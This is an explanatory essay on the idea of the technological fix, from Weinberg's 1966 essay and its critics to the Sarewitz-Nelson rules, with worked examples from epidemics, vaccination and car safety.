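# Technological fixes in crises: can technology replace social and behavioural responses?

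## What is a technological fix?

A technological fix is an attempt to solve a social problem with a device, so that people have to change their behaviour little, if at all. Common examples are safer cars, contraceptive devices and street lighting to reduce crime. Many people use the phrase critically, to mean a quick remedy that does not address the cause of a problem. Governments tried the idea on a large scale during the Covid-19 pandemic by issuing phone apps to warn people who had been near an infected person.

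The term "technological fix" comes from Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) noted that the American government was turning its attention from reactors and rockets to poverty, race relations and decaying cities, and asked whether technology could replace social engineering in dealing with these problems. By social engineering he meant the traditional approach of using laws, moral appeals, education and organisation to change what people want to do, and so how they behave.

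### Weinberg's question and his answer

Weinberg argued that technical problems are easier to solve than social ones because they require far fewer decisions. A social problem exists, in his view, because many people, each acting alone, behave in a way that society finds unacceptable. Solving it means persuading many of them to have fewer children, drive more carefully or give up a racial prejudice. By comparison, mobilising the Manhattan Project was simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy. An earlier version of the talk, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (April 1966), adds that an engineer who had agreed to work on the bomb did not have to agree again before every experiment. Technical success is also easier to recognise, since a hydrogen bomb either goes off or doesn't, whereas nobody can say when a city has been renewed enough.

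Weinberg asked whether engineers could find "Quick Technological Fixes" for social problems. In his 1966 definition, a fix would either eliminate the problem without changing people's social attitudes or alter the problem so that it became easier to resolve. Later writers often quote a shorter definition from *Beyond the Technological Fix* (Weinberg, 1978), which describes a means of resolving a societal problem through technology "with little or no alteration of social behavior". The shorter definition leaves out making a problem easier to resolve, so the idea sounds more ambitious than it originally was.

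His favourite new example was the intra-uterine device (IUD), a contraceptive that a clinician places in the womb. A woman on the pill needs motivation every day, and a lapse can undo the previous month's effort, whereas with the IUD she needs it only once. Weinberg told his April audience that the Indian government was supplying five million of the devices a year and hoped to cut annual births from 20 million to 13 million. He acknowledged that women still had to be persuaded to accept the device, and he mentioned with approval a proposal to pay them a flat fee for doing so, which is social engineering by his own definition. He also conceded that the IUD deals with only part of the problem where a man's standing depends on the number of his children. In April he said that it made an impossibly difficult social problem "soluble", but in the version printed in December he said that it made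 the problem "much less hopeless".

The historian Sean Johnston (2018) points out in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* that the pill leaves control with the woman who takes it, while the IUD always involves a medical authority. A technological fix that leaves people with fewer decisions to make can also hand some of those decisions to someone else.

Weinberg took the example of the safer car from Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, whom he had heard say on television that he was interested in remedies, not causes. Weinberg wrote that a safer car would cut traffic deaths sooner and probably more surely than a campaign to teach careful driving, even allowing for the time manufacturers would need to develop and adopt it. His answer to people who insist on driving drunk was a car that would protect them in a severe crash. By 1978 he was citing seat belts and air bags.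 Air bags need no cooperation from passengers, but seat belts protect only people who fasten them, and they must do so on every trip.

The same paper also describes a behavioural remedy that was, by Weinberg's own figures, very effective. The United States had cut its speed limit to 55 miles per hour to save oil, and he reckoned that the limit had probably saved 10,000 lives a year as well. He objected that it slowed every driver down, and that a more efficient car would have saved the oil without doing so.

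Weinberg answered no to the question in his title. He granted that technological fixes are temporary, do not reach the heart of a problem, create new problems as they solve old ones, and need "a positive social action" to put them into effect. He concluded that technology "will never replace social engineering", but that it can give the social engineer more options and buy time, so that a society can change gradually where it might otherwise have changed violently. In April he had said, more tartly, that technology might make social engineering "less futile". Twelve years later, writing about nuclear power, he said that neither technology nor social engineering was sufficient alone.

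Popular accounts often leave out Weinberg's answer that technology would not replace social engineering. Johnston (2018) opens *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, an article for engineers, by saying that Weinberg "seemed to imply" that technology would soon solve all our social problems. The support for that reading is mostly in Weinberg's letters. In 1965 he suggested to Emmanuel Mesthene, who ran a Harvard programme on technology and society, that one might ask "will technology make social science obsolete?" In June 1966 he told Nader that the case of car safety was persuading him that technology could replace social engineering "to a much greater extent than I had suggested". Johnston, who found these letters in the archives, concludes that Weinberg's definition of a technological fix kept shifting, from a stopgap that gives social methods time to work to large systems that make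 those methods unnecessary. But Weinberg still answered no on the last page of his 1966 essay, so it is a mistake to cite the essay as a plain argument for replacement.

### Where the idea came from

The term "technological fix" dates from the weeks after the Watts riots of August 1965, which lasted a week in a Black neighbourhood of Los Angeles and followed harsh police treatment of a motorist. Johnston recounts that two days after the riots ended, Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's special assistant for science and proposed air conditioners for slum housing, since riots seemed to come in the hottest weather. He put the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings. The aim was to make riots less likely until deeper social changes could take hold. The plan did nothing about the racism and poverty behind the anger, and Weinberg himself called it superficial and possibly heartless. But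 he liked the general principle and named it the "Cheap Technological Fix". He promoted it energetically, and seven periodicals printed the Chicago version of his talk within about a year.

The idea of a technological fix is older than the name. Johnston (2017), in *Technological parables and iconic illustrations*, traces it to Howard Scott, a self-taught engineer who led the American technocrats, a movement that wanted technical experts to run society in place of politicians and financiers. In a 1921 newspaper interview, Scott told a story about streetcar passengers who crowded onto open platforms, where they could fall and hurt themselves, despite signs, ordinances and policemen. Engineers then solved the problem by building cars without platforms. Scott repeated the story for decades, and his followers were still printing it in the twenty-first century. Johnston points out in a note that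 the companies arguably enclosed their platforms because they were paying compensation to injured passengers and governments were threatening to regulate them. The new design made the signs unnecessary, but legal and financial pressure seems to have brought it about. Richard Meier, a wartime chemist who became a planner, was a more scholarly forerunner. He wrote in 1956 that one can often restate a social problem as an engineering problem and then solve it. Weinberg came across Meier's work and recognised his own view in it, but Johnston has found no evidence that Weinberg knew the technocrats' writings when he formed the idea.

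### Four claims under one name

The debate about technological fixes runs together four claims about a technology and the behaviour that it bears on:

1. The technology removes the need for people to change their behaviour.
2. The technology reduces the change that people need to make.
3. The technology buys time in which people can change.
4. The technology works only alongside a change in behaviour.

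Scott's streetcar is an example of removal. With the platform gone, people cannot stand on it, whatever they think of the rule against doing so. A claim of removal is the strongest kind and the easiest to refute, because a critic only has to show that the result still depends on some change in behaviour.

The IUD is a case of reduction because it replaces hundreds of decisions with one. The argument here is about how much change remains and whether that part is easier to obtain than the whole was. It may not be, since one difficult decision can be a greater obstacle than many small ones, which is presumably why people discussed payments for the Indian scheme.

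To claim that a technology removes or reduces the need for a social or behavioural response is to claim that it can substitute for that response, fully or partly. If the technology is a good substitute, people can relax some of what they were doing and end up no worse off.

Buying time is harder to classify. The air conditioners temporarily replace social reform, but the argument for them fails if nobody uses that time for reform. Weinberg's grandest example, the hydrogen bomb, has the same weakness. He credited it with keeping a kind of peace between the great powers, but he called that peace "metastable", meaning that it held for the moment but could not become permanent unless the gap between rich and poor nations eventually closed. Judging such a claim requires looking at what happened afterwards, not just at how well the device worked in its first year.

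The remaining technologies work only alongside a change in behaviour. They are complements, meaning that each is worth more when another measure is also strong. Weinberg came round to this view of nuclear power, arguing in his 1978 paper that better reactors would not be enough because competent people must look after a reactor for as long as the radioactivity lasts. He compared these people to the professionals who have maintained the Dutch dikes for about a thousand years. A well-designed reactor is worth much less if the people looking after it are careless.

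The distinction between substitutes and complements matters for policy. A government with a good substitute can spend less on persuading people, while one with a complement has a reason to spend more, because persuading each person now achieves more. The distinction also affects how to interpret evidence. Showing that a technology did not remove the need for behaviour change refutes the claim that it is a full substitute, but not the claim that it is a complement. Evidence that a technology helped where people were also changing their behaviour does not show that it could have replaced that change. To tell substitutes from complements, one would want to compare how well the same technology worked where the behavioural effort was strong and where it was weak.

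### Some terms from epidemics

An epidemic fits Weinberg's account of a social problem fairly well. Its course depends on many people's small decisions about whom to meet, whether to wear a mask and whether to stay at home with a cough, and no president can make those decisions for them.

The basic measure of an epidemic is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. When R is above 1 the epidemic grows, and when it is below 1 the epidemic shrinks. As a rough approximation,

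R = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious.

Suppose a person infected with an invented disease meets ten people a day, has a 5% chance of infecting each of them, and stays infectious for six days. Then R is 10 × 0.05 × 6 = 3, and a hundred cases lead to three hundred. Halving everyone's contacts lowers R to 1.5, so cases still grow, but more slowly. If infected people also spend only three of their six infectious days among others, R falls to 0.75 and a hundred cases lead to seventy-five.

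Behavioural measures are steps against an epidemic that depend on what people do. Distancing reduces the number of contacts, masks lower the chance of infection during each contact, and isolation reduces the number of days an infectious person spends around others. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a broader category called public health and social measures. WHO's *From evidence to action* (2026) describes these as non-pharmaceutical interventions that reduce the risk and scale of transmission, and includes symptom screening among its examples.

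We can also use the formula to calculate how much a technology substitutes for behaviour. If R is 3, behavioural measures must cut transmission by more than two-thirds for the epidemic to shrink. If a technology halves transmission, they need to cut the remainder by only a little over one-third. That would be a large technological fix in the sense of reduction.

Contact tracing means finding the people an infected person may have infected, to warn them, test them or ask them to isolate. WHO's (2024) guideline also includes assessing and supporting them. Who counts as a contact depends on how the disease spreads, how long and how closely two people were together, and how ill the infected person was at the time. The guideline lists three kinds of digital tool: those for managing an outbreak response, those for tracking symptoms, and those for detecting proximity, which include the best-known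 pandemic apps.

Contact tracing does not suit every disease, because tracers have to reach a contact before that contact infects others. The time they have depends largely on the serial interval, the gap between the start of symptoms in one person and in the person they infect. This interval is short for influenza, so WHO (2026) suggests against contact tracing in influenza epidemics and pandemics, except for the first cases of an emerging strain.

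Test, trace and isolate means finding cases, finding their contacts and keeping both away from other people. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, Trace and Isolate (Module 7)* treats these steps as a single system, with questions about both the technologies that were available and the factors that may have influenced public compliance. It makes sense to consider them together because the success rates of the steps multiply. Suppose that testing finds half of all infected people, tracing reaches half of their contacts, and half of the contacts reached stay at home. Then only one in eight contacts of infected people isolates. A technology that reached every contact of the known cases would double that to one in four, but it would add nothing if nobody stayed at home.

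## Why do critics distrust technological fixes?

Criticism of technological fixes began soon after Weinberg's first talks and grew through the 1970s, as many Americans lost faith in large technologies. Johnston links this change to the Vietnam War, in which advanced weapons did little against a resourceful enemy, and to fears about nuclear power and pesticides.

Some critics predict that a technological fix will fail or do damage, which evidence can test, while others object to a fix even if it works. Weinberg himself gave an example that helps separate these objections. In April 1966, he described soma, the happiness drug in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, as "the ultimate technological fix". Soma removes unhappiness without improving how people treat one another. Anyone who objected to it even if it always worked and harmed nobody would be making a claim about values, which no clinical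 trial could settle.

### Symptoms and causes

Critics most often complain that a technological fix treats a symptom without addressing its cause. In 1967 Weinberg recommended electronic burglar alarms, which make break-ins riskier for burglars. He admitted in the same paper, which Johnston quotes, that alarms do nothing about poverty, broken homes and other causes of crime. The philosopher Alan Drengson went further and argued that an incomplete fix can hide the source of a larger problem.

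Critics who object that a technological fix leaves the root cause in place predict that the problem will continue or return in another form. This is plausible for burglary, since an alarm on one house may send the burglar next door. It is less plausible for road deaths. A driver may crash because he is drunk, but he dies because his head hits something hard, and a padded interior deals with that cause well. Most harms have several causes, and calling one of them the root is partly a judgement about which one society should tackle.

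Relief can also be worth having while the cause persists, as it is when doctors treat symptoms. In *Book Review*, an assessment of Johnston's later book on techno-fixers, Wunsch (2021) calls air conditioners a ludicrous cure for the effects of racial discrimination. He adds that somebody in a poor flat might still be glad of one, especially if someone else paid for the electricity.

This defence fails if the relief is illusory. It also fails if the relief weakens the effort to find a cure, but that is a separate criticism. Weinberg thought it was self-evidently easier to put filters on cigarettes than to persuade smokers to quit, and he was right. But filtered cigarettes still kill people. He had compared how hard the two remedies were to apply, which is little guide to how well they work.

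### Poverty and the structure of social problems

In his April lecture, Weinberg claimed that technology had "in a sense" solved poverty. Marxists had wanted to abolish profit, which meant persuading or forcing many capitalists to give something up. Mass production and automation, he argued, had instead expanded output until there was more than enough for everyone, even though society still distributed it unfairly. He acknowledged that this fix had taken a hundred years.

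In *Reflections on Alvin M. Weinberg*, the sociologists Burns and Studer (1975) argued that poverty was much harder to solve than Weinberg had suggested. They did not object to safer cars or the polio vaccine, which suit values that people already hold. But in a passage that Johnston reproduces, they accused Weinberg of ignoring the social structure of poverty, including relative deprivation and rising expectations.

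Relative deprivation means being badly off compared with other people. Suppose one household earns £10,000 a year and its neighbour earns £50,000, and new technology doubles both incomes. The poorer household can now buy twice as much, but it still earns a fifth of what its neighbour earns, and the gap has grown from £40,000 to £80,000. Weinberg's fix has relieved poverty if poverty means going without food and heating, but not if it means having far less than others. So the two sides disagreed partly about the facts and partly about what poverty is.

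Burns and Studer also said that Weinberg's approach confined him mostly to "second-order" problems, which earlier technological fixes had caused. Car safety fits that description, but riots and war fit it poorly.

In *Science policies for reducing societal inequities*, Woodhouse and Sarewitz (2007) turned the worry about inequality into a claim that others could try to refute. They proposed as a "law" that new technology in an unequal society tends to benefit the rich and powerful most. Their evidence included a 1999 estimate that less than 10% of the world's health research dealt with the problems behind more than 90% of the global burden of disease.

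They then looked for exceptions. They found that cheaper goods do less for equality than people usually believe, but that research on public goods, which benefit people whether or not they can pay, had a reasonable chance of narrowing the gap. The Gates Foundation and others had also increased research on tropical diseases, which shows that medical research need not favour the rich. On this evidence, the "law" reflects who usually pays for research and chooses its aims, and it need not hold when funders have different aims.

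### Remedies that cause new problems

Johnston quotes Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, who concluded from a set of twentieth-century cases that "most technological fixes leave us in a fix." Hughes thought large technical systems had become too complex to control. According to *How to get the best of us into our creations*, a 2005 Times Higher Education review of one of his books, he believed their managers could no longer prevent cascades of failures.

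Some technological fixes have caused new problems. The pesticide DDT rid soldiers of lice and crops of beetles for years before Rachel Carson described its effects on animals and people in 1962. Weinberg largely blamed the interstate highways for the decay of American cities. He also conceded in 1973 that the green revolution, which brought high-yielding crops to India, had put farm labourers out of work and undermined village society. He expected people to treat the damage from earlier fixes with new ones, and he called the result a "band-aid society".

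It is harder to show that *most* fixes turn out this way. Historians usually choose their cases after they know which technologies caused trouble. The meaning of the term has also shifted. Routledge, which published the 2004 collection containing Hughes's remark, describes a technological fix as a cheap and inappropriate remedy that usually creates more problems than it solves, and contrasts it with a "true technological solution". If people use the term this way, Hughes is right almost by definition, because a device that worked well would not count as a fix. A fair test would list devices by their purpose, before anyone knew the results, and then count the failures.

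Cars would be an awkward case for Hughes in such a count. Wunsch reports that American road deaths per mile driven have fallen to 7% of their 1923 level. He credits safety glass, seat belts, air bags and better highways, but also the laws that required them and the slow work of convincing the public. The figure therefore does not show what the devices would have achieved alone.

Weinberg's main defence was that social remedies are no better. Replying to Burns and Studer in 1976, he wrote that social fixes also have harmful and unforeseen side effects, and that they "have a history of going more awry" than technological ones because they address the underlying problem. In his 1977 talk on nuclear power, he gave Marxism as a large-scale example because of the suffering that followed it. His everyday example was a plan to rely on small solar generators, which he thought would leave people with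 less time and freedom.

The first part of this defence is sound, because if every serious intervention has side effects, their existence is no reason to prefer one kind to the other. The second part is a claim about frequency, and Weinberg gave examples rather than a count. He also compared a revolution with a safer car. It would be fairer to compare revolutions with nuclear weapons, and air bags with the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, a social fix that he had acknowledged was successful.

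His explanation reverses the complaint that technological fixes treat only symptoms, because a remedy that reaches deep into a society can disturb more of it. But the same is true of technologies that reach that deep, as his own remarks about the interstate highways illustrate.

### Technology without planned social change

Richard Meier, whose early work Weinberg had admired, became one of his more practical critics. They disagreed about "nuplexes", vast nuclear power stations that would desalinate seawater, irrigate deserts, make fertiliser and supply a surrounding industrial region. Weinberg promoted them to the presidential candidates of 1968 as the "Apollo of the '70s". He had earlier estimated that $4 billion a year would build enough desalting capacity to feed more than ten million additional people each year.

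The idea owed much to Meier's own writing from a decade earlier. By 1969, however, he was warning that earlier schemes of this type had been "dismal failures". Johnston reports that Meier blamed planners for neglecting "people problems" such as settlement, laws, customs, education, marketing and management. Desalted water is useful for growing crops only if farmers have moved to the desert, have a right to the land, know how to irrigate it and can sell what they grow.

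Meier argued that technological fixes need carefully planned social change to succeed, which makes them complements to social engineering. He did not oppose the fixes themselves. Comparing similar projects with and without such planning could test his claim. The nuplex provided no test because the Johnson administration did not pursue it.

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist and former Microsoft manager, made a similar argument in his 2015 book *Geek Heresy*. *Challenging the Technological Quick Fix*, an AAUP review of the book, reports his complaint that technology enthusiasts had not engaged with rigorous evidence. His "Law of Amplification" holds that technology magnifies the intentions and abilities people already have. On this view, computers help good schools but do little for badly run ones, so the places that most need a fix may benefit least.

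The economist Ernst Schumacher responded to the same difficulty by favouring technology that a society can already use, whereas Meier would change the society, at least in part, to suit the technology. Johnston describes Schumacher's "appropriate technology" as innovation that takes account of local needs, resources, labour and skills.

### Who makes the decisions

A technological fix that doesn't need the public's cooperation may also go ahead without its consent. In early 1967 Weinberg suggested to the Department of Defense that it build a wall between North and South Vietnam, and offered his laboratory's help. A month later, after consulting his peers, he called the idea "very amateurish". Bernard Barber, a sociologist of science, called Weinberg a "gifted amateur" and wanted science policy to stay close to the social sciences. These criticisms concern whether technical experts know enough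 about society, which one can judge by their record.

Another question is who should decide. Weinberg thought it dangerous to leave military doctrine to experts at RAND, a research institute that seemed to him to operate on its own. He proposed setting up two rival institutes to keep each other honest. Johnston objects that this still leaves the public out. Weinberg grew gloomier, and in 1988 he wrote to the sociologist Edward Shils that the history of nuclear power seemed to support the view that risky technology is "incompatible with liberal democracy".

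Whether people should have a say in a measure that would benefit them anyway is a question of values. But the objection that they lack a say does not apply only to technology. Officials also design laws and persuasion campaigns, sometimes with little consultation, and a legislature can vote on air bags just as it votes on speed limits. Similarly, The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* traces nuclear power's troubles to the industry's technocratic roots and calls for democratic debate, but considers it premature to abandon the technology.

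Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticises American politicians and technologists for describing AI as a force from outside society. In this account, people can only adapt their behaviour to AI or put up guardrails. Weinberg had promised devices that would take people as they are. If people must instead change to suit the technology, they have much less to decide through self-government.

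### Problems framed too narrowly

In a 1972 lecture in Bucharest, the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess argued that technical remedies look reasonable because their supporters define the problem too narrowly. Anker (2008), in *Deep Ecology in Bucharest*, prints the lecture, which survived only in a Romanian translation, and explains that Naess's targets included planners and designers who wanted to solve environmental problems without changing society. One of them, John McHale, thought the world needed a revolution in design but not in how people live.

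In *The Shallow and the Deep, Long-Range Ecology Movement*, Naess (1973) distinguished a "shallow" ecology movement from a "deep" one. The shallow movement fights pollution and resource depletion in isolation from ways of life, economic systems and power. Naess shared both aims but objected that pursuing them alone can make other problems worse. His example was anti-pollution devices, which increase class differences if they raise the price of necessities.

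Suppose the devices add £5 a week to the cost of necessities. A household with an income of £100 a week loses 5% of it, while one with £1,000 loses 0.5%. Economists can measure such effects, so this part of Naess's argument can be tested. A government can also partly address the problem by keeping the devices and compensating poor households.

Naess wanted much more than compensation. His deep movement had seven principles, including an equal right of all living things to flourish, opposition to class domination, and local self-government, and he insisted on considering all seven together. He called the movement's main tenets "clearly and forcefully normative", and evidence about pollution cannot show that they are right. He wanted technical skill and invention to grow exponentially in new directions, so he did not reject technology as such.

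Framing a problem broadly also has drawbacks. The more a solution has to include, the more people must agree before anyone acts, which was Weinberg's original reason for looking for technological fixes. Whoever broadens the frame also brings in values that others may not share, as Weinberg argued about water in 1966. Social engineers told people in dry regions to use less, while technologists proposed to supply more by desalting the sea. Weinberg sympathised with the social engineers but objected to their air of superior virtue. People liked green lawns and swimming pools, and he asked what right anyone had to deny them these if there was another way.

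### Solutionism

The writer Evgeny Morozov gave the critique a new form in his 2013 book about Silicon Valley, *To Save Everything, Click Here*. He took the word "solutionism" from architecture and urban planning, where it had come to mean "an unhealthy preoccupation with sexy, monumental, and narrow-minded solutions" to complex and contentious problems (quoted in The New Atlantis, 2013). Morozov uses it for the habit of recasting such problems, before anyone has properly examined them, as ones that technology can solve.

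Johnston regards solutionism as Weinberg's idea in the form of software, because an app can bypass education, self-discipline and political action. This comparison holds for the remedy, but Morozov sets out to question "both the means and the ends" and allows that there may be no problem to solve. Most of the older critics accepted that burglary, riots and poverty were problems and argued about what to do. Naess comes closest to Morozov, but still regarded pollution as a real problem and part of a larger one.

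One of his examples is the Quantified Self movement, whose members use phones and wearable sensors to record their own lives. According to The New Atlantis' *The Imperfectionist*, he thinks their hidden hope is to learn from the numbers who they are and what they really want. A more accurate sensor would not help them if measurement is the wrong way to find this out.

Driving shows how the definition of a problem can expand. Weinberg wanted to stop crashes from killing people. The Wilson Quarterly's *Technological Fixes* describes how, almost fifty years later, Google's finance chief looked forward to self-driving cars that would end accidents and traffic jams by keeping human fallibility in check. Almost everyone agrees that road deaths are a problem, but it is much less obvious that human fallibility is one, or that a society should want to use technology to eliminate it.

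Weinberg noticed in 1966 that a solution can come before its problem, and he approved. He doubted that people would have worried nearly so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not offered a neat answer. This is a fair reply to Morozov. People often put up with a hardship until someone shows them they don't have to, so a new device can draw attention to a real problem. A solution chosen too hastily may also turn out to work.

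Part of the critics' charge is that people choose a technology before examining the problem, which researchers can check against the record. Critics later made this charge against contact-tracing apps. Everyone agreed that the epidemic was a problem, but the question was how to define it. A government that sees the problem as a lack of information about who met whom will order an app, while one that sees it as people being unable to afford to stay at home will pay them to do so.

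## When can a technology solve a social problem with little change in behaviour?

A government choosing between a device and a campaign needs some way of telling in advance which problems suit a device. Daniel Sarewitz, co-author of the "law" about technology and inequality, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules for this in the journal *Nature* in December 2008. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, lists them:

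1. The technology "must largely embody the cause–effect relationship connecting problem to solution".
2. Its effects must be "assessable using relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria".
3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it "focuses on improving a standardized technical core that already exists".

A technology embodies the link from cause to effect when the device itself contains whatever makes the remedy work, so the user needs little skill or understanding. A standardised core is a basic design that people can copy from place to place and improve gradually.

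### Vaccines and reading lessons

Sarewitz and Nelson compared childhood vaccination with teaching children to read. Both matter to society, and researchers have studied both at length, but vaccination has made much more progress.

A vaccine prepares the immune system for a particular germ in much the same way wherever a child lives. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* reports the view that vaccination succeeds routinely in spite of "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system in the U.S." The benefit is also easy to see, which helps doctors, parents, school districts, insurers, manufacturers and regulators work towards the same end. Vaccination is more than two centuries old. It came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, so later scientists were improving something that already worked.

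Teaching children to read has no equivalent of a vaccine. Sarewitz and Nelson argued that no teaching method had stayed dominant for long and that there was no compelling evidence of improvement, even over a century. Many reading researchers would object that systematically teaching the sounds of letters does work better. But even a better method depends on a teacher who has learned it, has time for it and notices when a child is stuck, whereas a nurse can give a vaccine well without knowing any immunology.

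The gap may have other explanations. *The uneven evolution of human know how*, a set of slides that also contrasts medical care with education, lists differences in resources and in the underlying science among the possible reasons for uneven progress. A comparison of two fields, especially two extreme cases, cannot separate the effects of these differences from those of the three rules.

Vaccination also depends on behaviour. Each family has to keep only a few appointments, but nearly every family has to keep them. Measles is so infectious that about 95% of a population must be vaccinated to stop it spreading, according to *The long history of vaccine hesitancy*, an interview from MIT's school of humanities and social sciences. In a school of 400 pupils, that means no more than 20 can be unvaccinated.

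Sarewitz and Nelson acknowledged that people had opposed vaccines from the beginning, but argued that this had not stopped the technology's long-term advance, partly because the benefits are hard to dispute and partly because improvements to vaccines have resolved some of the objections. Their argument is good for the technology as a whole but weaker for a particular town, which can have a measles outbreak while vaccines go on improving elsewhere.

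Sarewitz also said that when a problem does not meet the rules, governments should not advertise research on it as likely to succeed in the short or medium term. They should describe it as exploration with a significant chance of failure.

The two men also applied their rules to climate change, with poor results so far. Hill reports that they favoured research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air over research on low-carbon energy. Since then the price of solar power has fallen by about 90%, while air capture still removes a negligible share of emissions. Governments did not follow the advice, so this is not a fair test of it. But a solar panel also has a standard core and an output that anyone can measure, so the rules could have led to the opposite recommendation.

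### Turning the rules into a score

Sarewitz and Nelson did not say how to combine their rules when a technology meets one well and another badly. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz suggest a method in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (2016). They first argue that meeting the rules does not guarantee progress, because invention is unpredictable. They also argue that progress is possible without meeting the rules, since Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no body of theory to support him and no standard core to improve. They therefore use the rules to screen out unpromising options.

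Experts rate how well a technology meets each rule, from 0 to 1. The person deciding then converts each rating, p, into a degree of confidence, g(p), and combines the three. If the rules have equal weight, the score is

F = [g(p₁) × g(p₂) × g(p₃)]^(1/3).

A cautious person's confidence follows g(p) = 3p² − 2p³, where p is the rating, and rises slowly until the rating is fairly good. An optimistic person's confidence follows g(p) = (1 − e^(−p)) / (1 − e^(−1)), which rises fastest at the start. At a rating of 0.2, the cautious person's confidence is 0.10 and the optimistic person's is 0.29.

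Because the formula multiplies the ratings, high ratings on two rules cannot fully make up for a low rating on the third. Ratings of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.6, but their cautious score is only 0.44. A rating of zero on any rule makes the score zero.

Almudi and colleagues tried the method on nineteenth-century dyes and present-day large-scale energy storage. They scored low as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8, and set a pass mark of 0.5.

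| Technology | Cause and effect | Standard core | Clear testing | Cautious score | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural dyes | Low | Low | Medium | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Synthetic dyes | High | High | High | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Batteries | Medium | Medium | Medium | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Pumped hydropower | Medium | High | Low | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Flywheels | Medium | Low | Low | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Compressed air | Low | Medium | Low | 0.18 | 0.37 |
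| Superconducting magnets | Low | Low | Low | 0.10 | 0.29 |

The dye example is weak evidence for the method because we already know that synthetic dyes won. The energy example is a real forecast. Batteries ranked first and just reached the cautious pass mark, but Almudi and colleagues thought that batteries large enough for the job were physically unfeasible. By 2024 California's grid had more than ten gigawatts of them, so the ranking has proved more accurate than the doubts. The batteries have not solved the whole problem, since they usually store only a few hours' supply.

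Volta's battery also counts against the veto, because the formula would have given it a score of zero if it failed two of the rules completely. A screening method that occasionally rejects an invention like Volta's can still be worth using if it saves a lot of money on hopeless projects, but nobody has counted how often each happens.

The formula does help explain why two people with the same evidence may choose differently. A cautious person would back only batteries, while an optimist would also back pumped hydropower. Almudi and colleagues associate the optimistic curve with an urgent problem or great dissatisfaction with how things are. Governments are in that position during an epidemic. Urgency can be a good reason to try something with a modest chance of success, but it doesn't make success more likely.

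Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules do not cover harm or consent. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* recommends studying unwanted effects, and involving the people affected well before the design is complete. One of its examples is a cheap water filter whose nanoparticles could make waste more toxic after people throw the filter away. Such a filter might still meet all three rules.

### Etzioni's shortcuts

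The sociologist Amitai Etzioni was willing to use technology on problems that nobody fully understood. Newberry's encyclopedia entry *Technological Fix* describes Etzioni's 1968 defence of technological "shortcuts". His example was better street lighting to discourage crime. Critics said it would merely move criminals to darker streets. Etzioni asked for their evidence and answered that "no one knows" where the criminals go, but that we do know crime has fallen where the lights are.

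He was right to ask where the criminals go, but not knowing the answer weakens both sides' arguments. If nobody has measured crime in the surrounding streets, nobody knows whether the lights reduced crime in the city or just moved it. Residents of the newly lit street have good reason to be pleased either way, but a mayor would want to know whether crime fell across the city.

Etzioni also argued that many social problems were so deep-rooted, and politicians so divided about how to transform society, that the choice was often "between treatment of symptoms and no treatment at all". This argument is strong where reformers have tried for decades and failed, but weak where a workable social remedy exists and lacks only money.

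In *Technological Shortcuts to Social Change*, Etzioni and Remp (1973) examined evaluations of four shortcuts: methadone for heroin addiction, Antabuse for alcoholism, the breath analyser for road safety, and gun control for crime. They counted an approach as a shortcut only if it did not require very large new resources, psychotherapy, total planning or a revolution. They were cautiously favourable overall, concluding, in the words of the publisher's summary, that technological handling of such problems "may be the answer".

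The four shortcuts require very different amounts of cooperation. Antabuse makes people ill if they drink, but someone who wants to drink can stop taking it. A breath analyser detects alcohol, but it keeps drunk drivers off the road only if police use it and courts act on the result. Gun control is a law about a technology, and by Weinberg's definition it is closer to social engineering.

Methadone is an opioid that prevents withdrawal, so patients can stop using heroin. In a 1973 book on methadone, quoted in Points History, Dorothy Nelkin objected that addiction was a response to "real and overwhelming social or psychological difficulties" that no simple technological fix could resolve. Later evidence favours the drug more than her objection would suggest. *Drugs and Drug Policy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, refers to methadone's "amply demonstrated success" but notes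 that it remains politically controversial.

But Nelkin was right that methadone treatment was not simple. In the early 1970s New York's methadone programme grew so fast that it no longer had waiting lists. *Expansion of opiate agonist treatment* mainly credits Gordon Chase, the city's health services administrator, who was determined to offer every heroin user prompt treatment. Methadone existed in every city, but treatment grew fastest where an official organised clinics to supply it.

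### Passive protection

Some devices avoid Antabuse's weakness because they work without repeated action by the person they protect. Public-health specialists call this passive protection. An air bag is an example, whereas a seat belt is active protection because the wearer must buckle it on every trip.

A device that people must choose to use can protect them better than a passive one. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that a lap-and-shoulder belt cuts the risk of death for someone in the front seat of a car by about 45%. An air bag cuts it by about 14% for someone without a belt, and cuts the remaining risk by about 11% for someone wearing one.

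Suppose 100 people would die in crashes with neither device. Air bags alone would save 14 of them, and belts alone would save 45 if everyone wore them. If only 14% of people wore belts, as in the United States in the early 1980s, belts would save about six. If 91% did, as in recent years, they would save about 41. The two devices would save equal numbers when about 31% of people wore belts. (This assumes that belt wearers have as many serious crashes as other people, which is probably not quite true.)

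Air bags save more lives when people don't wear seat belts. Adding them saves 14 lives per 100 when nobody wears a belt, but only about six when everyone does. Air bags are therefore a partial substitute for the behavioural measure, wearing a belt, but a poor one. A country that relied on air bags and gave up on belts would lose many lives, even if drivers didn't respond to safer cars by taking more risks.

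Laws and police enforcement did much to increase belt wearing. Air bags also needed a law, and Congress made them compulsory in new cars in the 1990s. Air bags can deteriorate as well, and inflators made by the Japanese company Takata could explode after years of heat and humidity. This led to the largest recall in American history. Millions of owners had to take their cars to a dealer, even though air bags were designed to work without any action from drivers.

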